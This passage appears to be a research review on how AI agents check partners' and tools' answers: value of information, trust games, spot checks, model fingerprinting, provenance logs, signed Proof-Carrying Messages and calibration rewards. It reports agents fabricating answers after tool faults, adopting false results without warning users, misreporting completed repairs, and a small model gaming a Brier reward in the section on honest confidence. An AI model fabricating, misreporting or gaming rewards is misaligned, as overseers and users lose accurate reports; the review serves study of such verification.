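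Instructions to be sceptical can cause such false alarms. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with what they already knew, the models adopted planted false answers 67.6% of the time, down from 75.4%. But their accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. If avoiding a false answer is worth as much as keeping a right one, the instruction helps only when more than about 30% of the results are false (3.3/(3.3 + 7.8)). Telling the models to use further tool calls to verify conflicts reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy.

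An agent can also discard an answer without checking it. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove that the best rule has two thresholds if the agent can easily get the true probability that an answer is right. The agent accepts answers above the upper threshold, discards those below the lower one, and runs a more resource-intensive check on those in between. If the loss is 5 for a perfect check, 100 for accepting a wrong answer and 40 for discarding a correct one, the agent should accept answers above 95%, discard those below 12.5%, and check the rest.

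How much this saves depends on how often the lightweight signal is decisive. On small Sudoku puzzles, a method built on the rule solved 43.1% of puzzles with 2.87 intensive checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% and 5.32 checks when it verified every step. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight signal was less decisive, it solved 60% of problems with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks.

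### Information that cannot change a decision

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision reduces the expected loss from that decision. *ToolGate* (2026) traces the idea to Howard (1966). If the agent would make the same choice whatever it learned, the value is zero, even if the agent is very uncertain.

A scenario from Chu and Huang shows how to calculate it. An agent has three jobs to do, and the first and third are of the same type. For each job, it can use a partner for free or pay for a backup that never fails. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at this type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% if it isn't. A software update after the first job may change the partner's ability. The backup for the third job costs 3.50, and the agent loses 12 if that job fails.

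An agent that doesn't know how the first job went should expect to lose 3.94 by using the partner for the third, so it should pay 3.50 for the backup instead. If it knows that the first job succeeded, which happens 72% of the time, the expected loss falls to 3.18 and the partner is the better choice. If it knows that the first job failed, the expected loss rises to 5.88 and the backup is better. The average cost is then 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.50 = 3.27, so knowing the first result is worth 0.23. Knowing the second result is worth nothing here, because the partner's ability at that type of work is unrelated.

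### Checking teammates in a survival game

How often an agent checks a partner's answers should depend on the partner's record, because a good record lowers *p*. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows the part that comes from its own arithmetic puzzle. In each round, an agent can pass, submit a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. A correct password frees all the survivors, who keep their unspent coins. A wrong one kills the agent that submitted it, and if nobody submits a password, a random agent dies.

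Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a fixed schedule. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last column covers only the games after the partner's single error.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Change | Partner wrong in first game only |
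| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by about 60% to 85% when the partner was reliable. One early error eliminated this reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro and shrank it for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. It did not change how much Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked, though its average rose to 2.87 when the partner failed in the fourth and fifth games.

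The Claude models aimed a larger share of their checks at their partner's puzzle when the partner failed in the first two games than when it failed in the first and fifth. Counting only games in which the partner was right, the share was 53% compared with 37% for Opus, and 57% compared with 24% for Sonnet. The total number of checks hardly changed. Suspicion also lasted after the clustered failures. In the final three games, Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at the partner, which had been right since the third game. Clustering may not be the whole cause, because a partner that fails twice at the start also has no early successes.

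Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reduced its checking, had the lowest score in every condition. Its agents survived 44% of the time in the runs with failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. A check uses up an agent's turn, so a team that keeps checking can't escape. But the game is designed to penalize delay, and a team that checked this much might do better where waiting does less harm.

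The best amount of checking also depended on the partner. With a reliable partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins per agent per game and Sonnet earned 3.08. When the partner failed in the first two games, Gemini earned 1.92 and Sonnet earned 2.71.

The samples are small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. GPT-5.4-mini's reduction could be due to chance. Chen marks it as statistically significant in the results but writes in the appendix that its confidence interval includes zero.

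### Buying tests at a stated price

Chen's game shows that some models adjust their checking to a partner's record, but not whether they check the right amount. Chu and Huang's 324 priced scenarios, with three decisions each, show whether they do. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began. The test was worth its price in 42 of these but not in the other 32.

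| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Unnecessary tests bought, of 32 | Useful tests skipped, of 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Overall, the models bought an unnecessary test in 48% of the cases where they could, but skipped a useful one in only 7%. The first column is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek and Qwen because it counts as errors any replies that the scoring program couldn't read.

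In one scenario, a team working with an archive can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The expected cost of the whole task is 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it, or 9.962 before the fee. The information from the test saves about 0.046, less than a sixth of the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it.

That mistake raised the expected cost by only 2.5%, so a high count of unnecessary tests doesn't imply large losses. But 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. All but one of the 108 were of the partner that was certain to stay, not the one that might be replaced. Information about a partner that stays remains valid for longer, but the models tested that partner even when they had no use for the result.

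The models were worse at learning about a partner from the work itself. In 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slightly higher immediate expected cost than the alternative but revealed how good a partner was. For example, an agent planning a route could reserve two advisers' routes at an immediate expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost of the whole task from 9.282 to 8.681. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best first move in all 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

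Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the model could buy the information as an audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times but never chose the informative work. It seems to respond more to the offer of a check than to the value of the information.

Better estimates of a partner's reliability don't necessarily fix this. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right, and Haiku corrected six but got five wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), however, concludes that well-calibrated probabilities are key to agents' decisions about whether exploring further is worthwhile. Developers can also build the calculation into the agent. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for an agent deciding whether to ask its user a question. In four domains,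 including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

### Doubting an answer and using it anyway

Agents without a list of priced tests often make the opposite mistake of trusting too much. Yang and colleagues' agents tended to make more tool calls when the results were false, which suggests that they noticed a problem. Yet when they adopted a false result from search or a code tool, they warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from the code tool, they had already mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the runs. A check has no value if the agent ignores the result, so *d* has to include the probability that the agent acts on it.

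Stated reliability also had little effect. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results with a reliability score and told six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted 73.7% of the false answers labelled 0.95 and 71.5% of those labelled 0.10. A change that large in *p* should switch most decisions from accepting to checking.

Other studies find that agents accept bad tool results too readily. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of the runs with a tool fault ended in a confident invented answer. This happened when the agent accepted the faulty data as soon as it saw it. More capable models may not be more careful. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents adopted a prediction tool's output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. Agents in Chen's game may have checked less partly out of the same habit, which does no harm while the partner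 is right.

### Why an agent may never learn that it was wrong

Chu and Huang state the probabilities in their scenarios. Chen's agents could infer an error when two answers to a puzzle conflicted or when a password failed. But an agent using a commercial answer service knows neither *p* nor *d*, and it usually gets no signal when it accepts a wrong revenue figure. *ToolGate* describes the same difficulty for tool calls in general, since a run shows the outcome with the call or without it, but never both.

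This is a case of one-sided feedback, also called "apple tasting", because a sorter learns whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a learner that predicts whether two sources of labels disagree, and finds out whether it was right only when it predicts that they do.

One-sided feedback makes too much trust harder to correct than too little. Suppose an agent thinks that 10% of a service's answers are wrong, but the true rate is 3%. In the earlier example, it will check every answer and soon learn that the service is better than it thought. If it thinks the rate is 3% when it is 10%, it will check no answers, so it won't discover its mistake. Each answer then costs it 3 more on average than if it had checked (8 − 5). Too little trust goes uncorrected only if it makes the agent stop using the service altogether.

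A correct estimate can also become outdated. Chu and Huang point out that providers update their models without announcing it. Months of good answers from the old model are weak evidence about the new one, and an agent that stopped checking because of them cannot notice a decline unless it can detect the model change directly.

### Random spot checks

A partial remedy is to check a small random share of the answers that the agent would otherwise accept. Kiyani and colleagues build such checks into their method because, when an easily obtained signal is nearly always favourable, the agent would otherwise accept errors without getting any feedback on them. The answers have to be chosen at random because checking only suspicious ones would miss errors in answers that look fine.

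The number of checks needed to find a problem depends on how common it is, not on how many answers the agent receives. If 10% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, each random check finds an error 8% of the time. The chance that 36 checks find nothing is 0.92³⁶, or about 5%. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same calculation for audits of AI providers. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit detects 1% of those cases, about 3,000 audits are needed for a 95% chance of catching the provider.

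Finding one error isn't enough to justify checking everything, because even a service that is wrong only 3% of the time will more likely than not show at least one error in 36 checks. With 200 checks, the agent would find about 16 errors at the higher rate and five at the lower one, a fairly clear difference. At a cost of 5 each, 200 checks make sense for a developer whose agents send a service thousands of questions, but not for an agent that asks it ten. Developers should therefore pool results across agents and tasks.

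There is little direct evidence on how well spot checks work. The best comes from *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), which varied the share of answers that its software checked in runs of 2,000 answers to mathematics problems. The software released no answers until the checks showed that no more than 40% of those above some confidence threshold would be wrong. It then lowered the threshold as evidence accumulated.

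| Share of answers checked | Answers before the first release | Share released | Errors among released answers | Runs that broke the limit at some point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

Checking a tenth of the answers instead of all of them meant that the software took ten times as long to release any and released half as many. The lower error rate probably comes from the stricter threshold, which the software kept for longer because it had less evidence. Khosravi and Huo write that errors stayed within the limit at every checking rate, which is true of the average at the end of the runs, but the last column shows that temporary breaches were more common with sparse checking. A 40% limit is also far too loose for most factual work.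 In their theory, halving the gap between a service's true error rate and the limit quadruples the number of checks required.

Spot checks can also take too long to correct a bad rule. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) tested Kiyani and colleagues' method, which includes random checks, on 400 mathematics problems with one of two small models as the cheap signal. The method was meant to accept no more than 20% of wrong answers, but it accepted 77% with one model and 58% with the other. Its mathematical guarantee allows this because it includes a margin that shrinks only as wrong answers accumulate. Hajihashemi and Shen's own method, which learns when to use each model and considers whether repeated answers agree, accepted 16%. Both methods used random checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checks helped.

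A developer who can run only a few checks might use them on questions where several agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when this works. In its model, nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases they share bad evidence, and each is then wrong 80% or 90% of the time. A checker that errs 2% of the time reviews about a quarter of the verdicts.

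| Verdicts checked | Wrong verdicts if bad evidence misleads 80% | Wrong verdicts if it misleads 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Closest votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Random selection | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Highest expected benefit | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Checking the closest votes is best when the bad evidence misleads 80% of the agents. When it misleads 90%, checking the closest votes is worse than checking votes at random, because 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong and are never checked under that policy. It is then best to check unanimous verdicts first. These figures come from an exact calculation, not from real agents. A developer can find out which policy is best only by first checking a sample of both close and unanimous votes.

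Some errors escape any number of spot checks. In *ProbeID* (2026), which tests whether a tool is still the one an agent expects, two replacement tools matched the originals on every test call but corrupted the calls agents actually made. A developer should therefore draw spot checks from the questions agents ask rather than from a fixed set of test questions.

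## Can an agent establish where an answer came from?

To notice that a service has switched models, an agent needs some way to tell which model wrote an answer. For the invented revenue figure of $4.2 billion, it might also want to know what the service read, which passage the figure came from, and whether the service did what it reports, such as opening the company's accounts. Outsiders can identify the model with some success, but for the other questions they depend mostly on records that only the service's operator can keep.

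### Which model wrote the answer?

The model name in a response is only text that the operator's software adds. But a model's writing has regularities that persist across subjects, so an outsider can try to recognise the model from its answers. *READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 100 models to 500 varied prompts of the kind that agents send. A small open model reads each prompt and response, and its internal activity while it reads the response serves as a fingerprint. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples to match fingerprints to models. If there are several responses, the method combines the classifier's probabilities across them.

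The best version of READER identified the right model 50.4% of the time from one response to a new prompt, compared with 1% for guessing. With 100 responses, it was right in 96.2% of 500 attempts. All 19 errors confused models from the same family, so READER may have the most trouble detecting when a provider swaps a model for a cheaper one from the same family.

READER needs no extra queries, because it works on answers the agent already has. But somebody must first collect labelled responses from every candidate model, and READER will name a candidate even if the true model isn't among them. It also assumes that a single model wrote all 100 responses.

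Some services that resell access to AI models seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models and that appear in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at three of these services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one on sale. Two services apparently answered requests for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

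Not all 11 cases look like fraud. In four of them, the match was a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which would hardly save the seller money. Those sellers may have upgraded, or the method may have confused related models. A correct match also didn't guarantee quality. The fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through the official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. The audit covers three model resellers, so it doesn't show how often ordinary answer services swap models.

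Text-based tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. Providers often add hidden instructions to a caller's request, which changes the wording of the response but not the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added instructions to five small models in three ways. Two established text-based tests wrongly reported a different model in 10 and 8 of the 15 cases, while AgentProv's own test did so in one.

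AgentProv checks a model's identity by comparing the tools it chooses with those chosen by a trusted copy of the claimed model. It sets 20 tasks, each with several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and repeats each task 50 times. The test told apart all 630 pairs among 36 models, and the 1,000 queries cost less than $1. However, a mix of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 passed as GPT-5.4 once the genuine model handled 40% of requests. The test also requires the caller to offer the model tools, which isn't possible with an answer service that accepts only questions.

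*API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to catch providers that swap the model on only some requests. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising each response would be if that model had written it. A legitimate change of settings, such as more randomness in the choice of words, shifts the scores of all the responses together. The method therefore corrects for any shared shift, then counts the responses that still look too unusual.

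When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one test, it never detected the swap, which replaced a Qwen model with the previous release from the developer's own platform. It wrongly flagged each honest provider at most 6.9% of the time. An audit cost under $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, the numbers that define it, so the method can't audit closed models such as Claude or GPT.

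A provider can also save money by running the right model with less precise numbers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared providers that offered the same model at different precision. With eight responses, its method distinguished them perfectly for one model but only somewhat better than chance for another. Many other audits need access to the model's internals or a provider that reports its model truthfully, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), and a caller with a truthful provider hardly needs the audit.

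Knowing for certain which model produced the revenue figure would tell the agent which error rate applies, but not whether the figure is correct. A verified name can also make an agent trust bad advice, as the experiments with labels showed.

### What did the service read?

An agent can't tell from an answer what the service read, so it needs a log. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, describes how to organise the log as a graph. The nodes are documents, tool outputs, claims and steps such as searches, and each link has a type, such as "supports", "contradicts" or "derives from".

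For the revenue answer, the full graph might show that the service read a news story, wrote down $4.2 billion, and only then searched for the firm's own page. A smaller graph drops the order of events and keeps only the links between evidence and claims. If text from the news story flowed into the claim but nobody has recorded whether the story supports it, this graph links them as a "candidate", meaning only that the story may have contributed. An agent could also use a complete log to trace several pages to one evidence root.

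How much a log proves depends on who wrote it and whether anyone could have changed it later. A model's own account of its search is weaker evidence than a record that the surrounding software made automatically. The survey of 71 works found few reports of logs that reveal tampering, and none of the benchmarks it lists tests the whole chain from source to answer. Its researchers chose and coded the works themselves, starting from 15 known ones, so they may have missed some.

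Provenance also has to survive the handover to the next agent. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests this with five checks:

- the agent's output is in the required format and contains a claim
- the claim's support status is the one the agent received
- the source is the same
- the evidence is the same
- the history lists the right steps and number of handovers

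Software can run these checks with little computation because it only compares the output with the input. An agent that repeats a false source label unchanged will pass all five.

### Which passage supports the claim?

A service can cite a passage for each claim, but a model that writes the citation as ordinary text can make it up. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes structured pointers that software can look up. In *TRACER* (2026), the model cites the numbered tool call and the source text behind each sentence, and marks whether the sentence quotes the text, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A checker with the tool-call log can then verify that the text appears in that call's output. Deciding whether an inference is reasonable still takes judgement, which *TRACER* leaves to another language model.

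*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a claim came from the source the answer names. In one example, an answer attributes a drug's effect on mortality to a patient's chart, but the finding comes from a clinical trial. A checker that pools all the evidence would find support for the claim and miss the wrong attribution.

ProvenanceGuard keeps each tool's output separate. It splits the answer into claims, finds the output closest in meaning to each one, and tests whether that output supports the claim. It then checks whether the output came from the source the answer names. It tests numbers and dates more strictly, failing a claim if any of its values is missing from the source text. This would catch a wrong year in "$4.2 billion in 2025" if the text mentioned only 2024, but not if 2025 appeared elsewhere in the text.

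On 361 claims from medical agents, ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 it should have blocked but also, going by the published rates, about 67 of the 222 good ones. It named the right source for 85.8% of the claims that could be scored. In a harder test with many similar sources, it got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 22.9% of the time. Checking a claim against ten web pages about one firm's revenue would probably be more like the harder test.

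Blocking a claim doesn't produce a better one. When Alvarez and colleagues ran the tool on 281 complete answers, it blocked 173. All 173 passed a second check after the repair step, but 144 of the repairs were cautious fallback replies rather than corrections.

A passage can support a claim even if the model didn't rely on it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) proposes a test for whether it did. The same model answers the same question again with only the passage, which counts as a source only if the answer is the same.

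Lin and colleagues asked three models, all now old, to point out the sentences behind their answers in five sets of 500 questions. The answer could be reproduced from those sentences in 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. They write that roughly half of the passages failed this test, but these averages imply failure rates of 26% to 47%. Some failures may come from a model answering differently when asked the same question twice.

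Their program, BLIP, finds passages that do pass. It first cuts the document down quickly, then removes sentences until any further removal would change the answer. This costs about as much as asking the original question. On documents of roughly 7,000 words, removing sentences one by one from the start took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much.

In the revenue example, this test would show where the model found the number but not whether it read the page correctly. A model that mistakes the 2024 figure for the 2025 one can repeat the mistake when given the same passage again. If the model gives $4.2 billion with or without the heading "Fiscal year 2024", BLIP will shorten the passage by removing the heading, the one line that would have alerted the agent to the error. The test also requires the full document and the same model, so the service would usually have to run it.

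### Did the reported action happen?

Agents also report what they have done, for example that they fixed a fault or checked the accounts. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of repairs to the code of a platform for AI agents. In six cases they found the repair in the file the announcement named.

None of the other four cases shows a missing repair. Two repairs turned up in a different file, and a third in a file of the same name in another directory. In the fourth case, the code was there, and the researchers could not reproduce their own negative verdict. The researchers also run both the platform and the agent that made the announcements. The study illustrates how a report can get the details of real work wrong, but ten cases from one platform can't give an error rate.

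If an agent's actions are logged, software can check many of the agent's reports directly against the log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) looks up whether the agent called a named tool and with what inputs, and sends only claims that need interpretation to a language model. This works if the log is accurate, but an agent that writes its own log can record opening a page it never opened.

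Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, tries to solve this with Proof-Carrying Messages, in which a claim travels with records that the agent could not have written. They rely on a hash, a short code that software calculates from data and that changes if anyone alters the data. Suppose the answer service's agent says that it fetched a page from the firm's website:

1. The agent's request to fetch the page goes to a signer, a separate service that the agent can't control. The signer holds the signing keys and adds the request to a log that the agent can't edit.
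2. Another program, the executor, fetches the page and reports the result to the signer. If the agent fetches the page itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. The signer calculates a hash for each record, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. It signs the root together with the number of records.
4. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message. Each comes with an inclusion proof, the list of other hashes needed to get from that record to the root.
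5. The signer signs the whole message, so nobody can change it or add to it afterwards.
6. The receiver recalculates the root and compares it with the signed one. It also checks that the records belong to this agent's work and that they match the claim.

If the log contains records A, B, C and D, the proof for C consists of D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. The receiver combines C's hash with D's, then combines the result with the hash for A and B. The final hash should match the signed root. The proof stays short as the log grows, with only 20 hashes for a million records.

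The receiver then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. If the agent's own report is the only evidence, the claim counts as unproven, no matter how many signatures the message has.

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, 712 of them false. It accepted 10 of the false ones (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All 10 used evidence that had gone out of date. In five of them, the agent sent a record of software passing its tests, although the code had since changed and the tests now failed. Of 83 honest messages, the system accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected two. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, so a determined attacker might get more false messages accepted.

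A signature shows who made a statement, and an inclusion proof shows that a record exists, but neither shows that the content is true. For the revenue answer, the messages could prove that the service's agent connected to the firm's website. The current version covers only four kinds of claim: that a test passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a particular file. None covers what a page says about 2025, so the agent could open the 2024 page and report its revenue as the 2025 figure, and the record of the visit could still be perfect.

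The sender also chooses which records to attach. A service could prove that it opened the page with the $4.2 billion figure but leave out the record showing that it also saw $3.9 billion in the 2025 accounts.

### What agent protocols let a receiver check

Two widely used protocols are A2A, which carries messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides an exchange under either protocol into three steps, in which an agent learns what a tool or another agent can do, sends a request, and gets a result. It recommends that developers add source labels and secure logs as safeguards at these steps.

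Ghosh reads the specifications much the same way, finding that neither protocol lets a receiver independently check what a sender says it did. A2A lets an operator sign its agent's description, but that signature doesn't cover the agent's messages.

Other standards add some of what is missing. RFC 9421 covers signatures on web requests, SCITT provides receipts showing that a statement is in a public log, and AP2 carries signed permission for purchases. Ghosh modelled which of the same 712 false messages each standard would let a receiver detect.

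| What the receiver uses | False messages accepted, of 712 |
| --- | --- |
| A2A, with or without a signed description of the agent | 712 |
| RFC 9421 signatures, with a check for repeated messages | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | 550 |
| AP2 permissions | 504 |
| RFC 9421, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

A signature from the sender hardly helps, because a lying agent can sign a false answer. SCITT detects forged records but has no rule for deciding whether a genuine record supports a particular claim. AP2 detects most of the false approvals but none of the 450 false claims about tests, websites and files.

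The comparison favours Ghosh's protocol because it uses the kinds of lies the protocol was built to catch, and because the other rows come from models of the specifications rather than from running the software. None of the lies is about whether a document supports a fact, which matters most for an answer service.

### What operators would have to expose

An operator that wanted to prove its answers' origins would have to give up some secrecy for each part.

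| To establish | The operator would have to expose | What weighs against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model wrote the answer | Access for auditors, or proof from secure hardware of what it ran | Reveals how the operator combines models and where it saves money |
| What the service read | A complete log of searches and pages, outside the agent's control | Reveals its search methods and possibly customers' private data |
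| Which passage supports a claim | The exact text the model saw, with enough context to show the year | Longer responses, and possible objections from publishers |
| Whether an action happened | Records from a separate signer and executor | Somebody has to run both and protect the signing key |

Proof-carrying messages add little computing overhead. A message with one claim takes 4 to 6 kilobytes, and the receiver can check it in about a millisecond. The sender has to wait about a second for the signer to update the signed root. Reorganising a service so that its tool calls run through a separate signer probably takes much more work. The signer also becomes the weak point, because anyone who steals its key can forge messages and approvals.

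Privacy is harder to fix. Proof-Carrying Messages hide the inputs to a tool call unless the sender chooses to reveal them, but the receiver still learns the agent's identity and the name of anyone who approved the request. The sender can't take back an input after revealing it. If a search log passes from agent to agent, outsiders could learn from it which company a customer is thinking of buying.

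An operator could protect its trade secrets by showing the full log only to an independent auditor, who would vouch for it. Callers would have to trust the auditor, and an audit of a sample can miss a swap that affects few requests.

For a public fact such as the firm's revenue, a passage that includes the year and a working link is more useful to an agent than any signature, because the agent can open the page and check the figure. Signed records are worth the effort when the agent can't repeat the step itself, for example when a service says that it searched a private database or that a manager approved a payment.

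## Which checking habits can be trained, and what does training achieve?

Few services supply signed records, so an agent depends mostly on its own habits, such as admitting doubt, citing pages that support its claims and remembering which partners were right. Developers can train these habits with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program or an AI judge scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question, and multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the training.

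### What a reward for right answers leaves out

Search agents are usually trained with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. A right answer gets the same reward whether the agent states it with 99% confidence or 20%, so the reward doesn't teach the agent to match its stated confidence to how often it is right. It also favours guessing over saying "I don't know", which always gets 0. *BAPO* (2026), which proposes a reward for admitting ignorance, reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never admit it.

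This reward also doesn't depend on the evidence behind an answer. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, four answers give the year 1945 and all earn a reward of 1. The first cites two independent sources, the second cites three pages that trace back to the same source, the third ignores a page that contradicts it, and the fourth cites a contradicting page as support.

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that training on right answers alone made a 30-billion-parameter search agent's evidence slightly worse. The agent's cited pages supported 5.3 of the roughly ten facts behind each answer, down from 6.2 before the training. The agent had learned a shortcut and tended to settle on an answer that fitted a few of the question's clues without checking the rest.

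### Rewards for honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found that search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, also tried to train that overconfidence away. Their agents had to state a confidence *q* with each answer, and the reward depended on both. The plain Brier reward subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- a wrong answer earns −*q*²

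If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of *q* = *p*, so the reward encourages honesty. But any answer given at zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. An honest model earns *p*² on average, which is only 0.04 for a question it has a 20% chance of getting right. Writing nonsense at zero confidence would earn only 0.04 less, so the model has little reason to work on hard questions.

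The margin-separated reward removes the tie:

- a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- a wrong answer earns −β₂*q*²

At zero confidence, a right answer now earns 1 and a wrong one still earns 0. Whether honesty still pays depends on the weights β₁ and β₂. The average reward is

*p*[1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)] − (1 − *p*)β₂*q*²

It peaks where its derivative with respect to *q* is zero:

2*p*β₁(1 − *q*) = 2(1 − *p*)β₂*q*

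*q* = *p*β₁ / (*p*β₁ + (1 − *p*)β₂)

For any *p* between 0 and 1, this equals *p* only if β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67%. Xuan and colleagues require only that both weights be positive, so a developer could use their formula and still train a model to be overconfident.

With equal weights, the new reward is also a rescaled version of an existing one. Dividing it by 1 + β gives a Brier reward with a penalty weight of β/(1 + β), and GRPO is insensitive to this rescaling. Xuan and colleagues tested a Brier reward with a penalty weight of 1/3, which matches the margin-separated reward when both its weights are 1/2. Any real difference between the two in the table below must therefore come mainly from the choice of weights.

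The table gives accuracy and the calibration gap in percentage points on SimpleQA Verified, whose questions were not in the training data. The agents searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Model | Right answers only | Plain Brier | Brier, weight 1/3 | Margin-separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 34.8%, gap 61 | 21.2%, gap 3 | 35.8%, gap 20 | 36.6%, gap 19 |
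| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 40.7%, gap 44 | 24.4%, gap 5 | 40.5%, gap 18 | 40.9%, gap 15 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.2%, gap 29 | 33.1%, gap 4 | 40.1%, gap 13 | 41.8%, gap 11 |

Across nine combinations of model and test, the margin-separated reward cut the gap by 23% to 68% and barely reduced accuracy. The plain Brier reward nearly closed the gap but lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points.

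Xuan and colleagues treat that loss as a sign that the models gamed the reward. The smallest model's results suggest that it did so by stating only 0% or 100% confidence, since its calibration gap equals its Brier score on all three tests and its other results fit this pattern. On SimpleQA Verified, it would have stated 100% on about 24% of the questions and been right on 89% of those. It would have stated 0% on the rest and been right on none, so in effect it had learned to decline those questions. A caller that ignored the 0% answers would receive fewer right answers than from the untreated agent, but hardly any wrong ones.

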